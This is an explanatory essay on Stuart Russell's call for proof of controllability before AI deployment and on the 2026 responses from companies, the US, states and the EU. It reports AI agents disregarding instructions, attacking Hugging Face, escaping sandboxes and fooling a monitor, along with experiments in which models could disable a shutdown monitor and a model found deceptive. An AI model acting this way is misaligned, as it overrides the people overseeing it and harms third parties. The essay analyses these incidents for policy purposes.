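*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rewrites a goal so that the agent pursues it without trying to avoid shutdown or changes to the goal. In one experiment, language models had to pass a set of tests and could disable the monitor that might shut them down for cheating. Giving them the rewritten goal in the prompt stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown. This is a more direct test than REVOIR of the behaviour Russell cares about, but a goal in a prompt is only an instruction, and OpenAI's agents disregarded their instructions.

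*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train a coding assistant without guessing the person's goal. The assistant learns to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the programmer. This avoids the problem of strange starting beliefs, but it is better suited to an assistant that works alongside someone than to an agent that works alone for days.

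This is thin evidence for a remedy that Russell and his colleagues formalised in 2016. The summer's break-ins also suggest that uncertainty may not be what today's agents mainly lack. Some agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew enough about people's wishes to have stopped, but carried on. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only if it already aims to satisfy human preferences, and AI companies don't yet have a reliable way to train that aim into a language model.

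## What does Russell ask of governments and companies, and what have they done?

In most countries, a company can release an AI model without showing that anyone could keep it under control. Russell wants governments to change that. According to The New World's *Germansplaining*, he told a conference in Munich that developers should have to show, before deploying a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strictly defined limit.

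A regulator that wants to stop a release normally has to find something wrong with the product. Russell's rule would shift the burden of proof to the company, which couldn't release a model if nobody knew how risky it was.

### One in 100 million

Russell compared AI with nuclear power. He said people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. For human extinction, he suggested that people might accept a risk of one in 100 million, similar to the risk from an asteroid. But some heads of AI companies put the risk from AI closer to one in ten. The gap is

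0.1 ÷ 0.00000001 = 10,000,000

With about eight billion people alive, a risk of one in 100 million means 80 expected deaths, and a risk of one in ten means 800 million.

The comparison is imprecise because only the meltdown figure comes with a time period. If the limit of one in 100 million applies to each year and the one-in-ten risk covers a decade, that risk is about 1% a year, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about a million. That is still so large that the choice of period hardly matters.

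The bigger weakness is that the one-in-ten figure isn't based on any measurement. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. Veiga (2026) notes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". The safety report also judged that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause one.

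So the factor of ten million compares a limit chosen as policy with a guess at the risk. But Russell's rule doesn't depend on the guess. If the true risk were one in 10,000, it would still be 10,000 times his limit. And a developer that can't tell whether its risk is one in ten or one in a billion hasn't shown that the risk is below the limit.

Critics could fairly reply that requiring a test nobody knows how to pass amounts to a ban. Ordinary testing can't show that a system passes. If a model completes some number of trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing a rate below one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million trials without a failure. Even if all 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review had been free of failures, they would have supported a limit of only about one in 47,000.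 The trials would also have to resemble real use, which isn't possible when the failure in question is human extinction.

### What a safety case could show

Engineers in other dangerous industries often deal with the same problem by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer breaks the overall claim into smaller claims that somebody else can check.

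For a hacking test, one such claim might be that the agent can't reach the internet. The evidence could be a report from an outside team that spent two weeks trying to escape the sandbox. Another claim might be that staff can stop every run within an hour, which the company could support with a drill.

Writing these claims down would probably have exposed some of the faults behind the summer's break-ins. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about whether their test had internet access, and either could have checked. OpenAI took more than a week to shut down the last of the models involved, and a drill might have revealed that problem in advance.

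A safety case can also estimate some risks numerically, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run in 1,000, and a monitor misses one escape in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one run in a million. But if an agent clever enough to beat the sandbox can also fool the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 2,000. This kind of dependence is a real concern, because Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's own monitors to judge that nothing real was at stake.

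A good safety case could therefore justify a claim about one agent in one environment, but not a claim that the risk of extinction is below one in 100 million. In January Russell proposed more modest requirements called "behavioral red lines", which are specific things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A developer could at least gather evidence on each of these, although proving that a system will never do something is as hard as proving that a risk is very small.

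The rule is also too narrow if it applies only before release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release, so the attack could have happened even under a strict release rule. To prevent something similar, governments would have to require a safety case before a company runs a dangerous test or uses a model internally.

### Why companies find it hard to stop alone

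Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop. According to Fortune, he told the news agency AFP in February that each of them "wants to disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He blames governments more, calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for them to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

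In Noema, he described this as a prisoner's dilemma. In the following example, the numbers show how good each outcome is for one company:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets one point more by racing than by pausing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

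However, Gardels reports that Russell also said Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop if everyone else does. This differs from a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would keep racing even after its rivals had stopped. If a company's leaders fear a disaster enough that racing alone is worth only 2 to them, they would prefer to pause if their rival did. With these numbers, they would pause whenever they thought the rival was more than 50% likely to do the same.

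If company leaders mean what they say, they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, but if they would cheat on an agreement, they also need to face penalties. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and that is a good argument for including penalties.

Russell also said a company would go out of business if it held back its next system until it had solved the control problem. That may be true of an open-ended wait, but companies can survive shorter ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

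The head of one company, whom Russell hasn't named, told him that governments won't intervene effectively until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". He saw this as the best case, because the alternative was that governments would do nothing and a bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. The months since July have partly tested his prediction. A break-in that killed nobody got governments' attention, but most of what they have done since is voluntary.

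Russell has proposed a security lock in chips to stop people from misusing open-weight models. It would depend less on restraint by AI companies. Daily Baltic reports that nobody would be able to remove the lock, but doesn't explain the design. The lock could, for example, block any model without a valid digital signature. This kind of lock wouldn't affect chips already in use, and whoever issued the signatures would have a lot of power over who could use AI.

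### "Not really even working on it"

Russell's harshest claim about the companies, as quoted in Noema, is that their own staff admit they don't know how to solve the problem and are "not really even working on it". He attributes this to "all the people in the company" without naming a person or a company, so it is best read as his summary of private conversations.

Taken literally, the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic aren't working on control is wrong. OpenAI has researched reward-seeking, and Anthropic has re-run its own incidents and reduced rule-breaking in its newer models.

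This work measures bad behaviour in existing models and makes it rarer, but it proves nothing about systems more capable than people. Russell probably means something stricter by "the control problem", since his research centre at Berkeley advocates "provably beneficial" AI.

The first half of the remark is much better supported. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic also chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over one with more training in respecting limits, which gives some support to Russell's complaint about priorities. Amodei says his company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That could mean a tenth or a half, and a figure would make it easier to judge who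 is right.

### The companies' responses

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, AI workers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories warn that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

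The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. The statement binds nobody and sets no limit on risk. But it confirms part of Russell's account, because the companies' own employees wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down on its own.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

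In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. Now he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Training would not have to stop.

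His plan begins with evaluators embedded in each company, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. After that, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a global agreement.

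Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. That is a real concession, since evaluators with this access could discover things the company would rather not publish. But the commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw it. The evaluators would help judge how safe a model is, which is part of what Russell wants, but the plan doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk for releasing it.

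Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, according to Samrat X and Sharma. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a standards body by mid-September. Such a body could eventually write the kind of limit Russell wants, though the companies would be setting it for themselves.

OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks the most like what Russell's rule would require. The company had tested the model before release and found it deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

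It still falls well short of Russell's demand. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and nothing obliged it to act on what it found. Passing the tests wouldn't prove a model safe either, because the model may have a fault they don't cover or may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay to its flagship line lasted only weeks.

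### The US government's response

In June, before the break-ins, President Trump signed an order that invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that officials can't use the review to approve or block a launch.

That same month, Amodei called for much stronger powers, arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Under Anthropic's proposed rules, developers of the most capable models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents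 within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

On 14 September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", but two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's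 preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
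| End of December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when |
| End of January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for these safeguards into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies set their own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak one. None of the pledges requires a company to hold back a model or to show that the risk of losing control of it is low. The accord might still move closer to Russell's rule, because the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

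The government's AI task force has also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so it can't show beforehand that a model is safe to release.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Some American states have binding laws. Illinois recently passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless appealed to the companies to slow down together. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

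A federal bill known as GAAIA would go further than the Illinois law. Its auditors would need a government licence and would judge both whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether it follows them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found nothing in an early text that would force companies to obey the auditors. But an aide to Representative Lori Trahan said the version they planned to introduce would require companies to do whatever an auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

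Congress may never pass that version, as the article's title suggests, but if it did, the law would come closer to Russell's demand than anything else here. An outside auditor would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and the company would have to comply. The law would still need to set a limit on acceptable risk, or each auditor would have to invent one.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As its title indicates, the bill would prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. It would bind companies, but it hasn't become law. A ban is stricter than Russell's rule, which would let a company go ahead once it had proved its system safe.

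### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and since 2 August the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

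The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that some lawyers dispute this reading of the law.

The outcome matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers the tests, the EU's rules have the same gap as a rule that applies only before release. If it doesn't, companies will have a strong financial reason to secure their tests. Either way, the Act doesn't set a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. An investigation that begins months after a break-in also isn't proof of safety in advance.

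### Objections to a slowdown

One objection is that a joint slowdown may be illegal. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse choices. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A government could avoid most of the problem by imposing the limit itself, as Russell's rule would, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The legal risk is greatest for the voluntary agreements that companies and the White House currently prefer.

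Another worry is that a slowdown would leave AI in the hands of a few firms. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in September that AI "can't be controlled by a handful", according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* (2026). Large companies can afford safety cases and auditors more easily than small ones. If the largest companies also write the standards, they could write them to suit themselves.

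Governments can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as Anthropic proposes. A start-up building a scheduling assistant then wouldn't need a safety case about loss of control. A new company competing with the leaders would still need one, which would protect the leaders to some degree. Whether the rules are worth this drawback depends on how dangerous the models are, which safety cases are supposed to establish.

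The self-interest of the people giving the warnings is harder to dismiss. An alarming claim has advertising value, and rules written now could keep out later rivals. Samrat X and Sharma reply that company heads may be trying to fool the public while AI is dangerous anyway.

We can't tell whether a warning is true from the motives of the people giving it. It helps to look at what people stand to lose from their own proposals. A company loses nothing by saying it favours slowing down, but outside evaluators with wide access could embarrass it, and a law that let officials block its models could cost it billions. Researchers outside the big companies can have interests too. Yoshua Bengio told AFP in September that humanity is "losing control" of AI. That same week, a non-profit he founded received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments to develop safer AI.

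China is probably the most serious obstacle. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules, and that democracies currently have a substantial lead in computing power. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, that lead will shrink, and the world could end up with equally dangerous systems under an authoritarian government.

Amodei answers that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead. That works only while the slowdown is shorter than the lead. A country twelve months ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, but it can't do that every year unless its rival slows down too. A country also gains little strategically by being first to build a system that its own developer can't control.

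China's government may see this as well. Xi Jinping warned in July that AI must be kept from evading human control, according to Veiga. An agreement would still need a way for each side to check what the other was training, which Amodei lists among the hardest parts of his plan.
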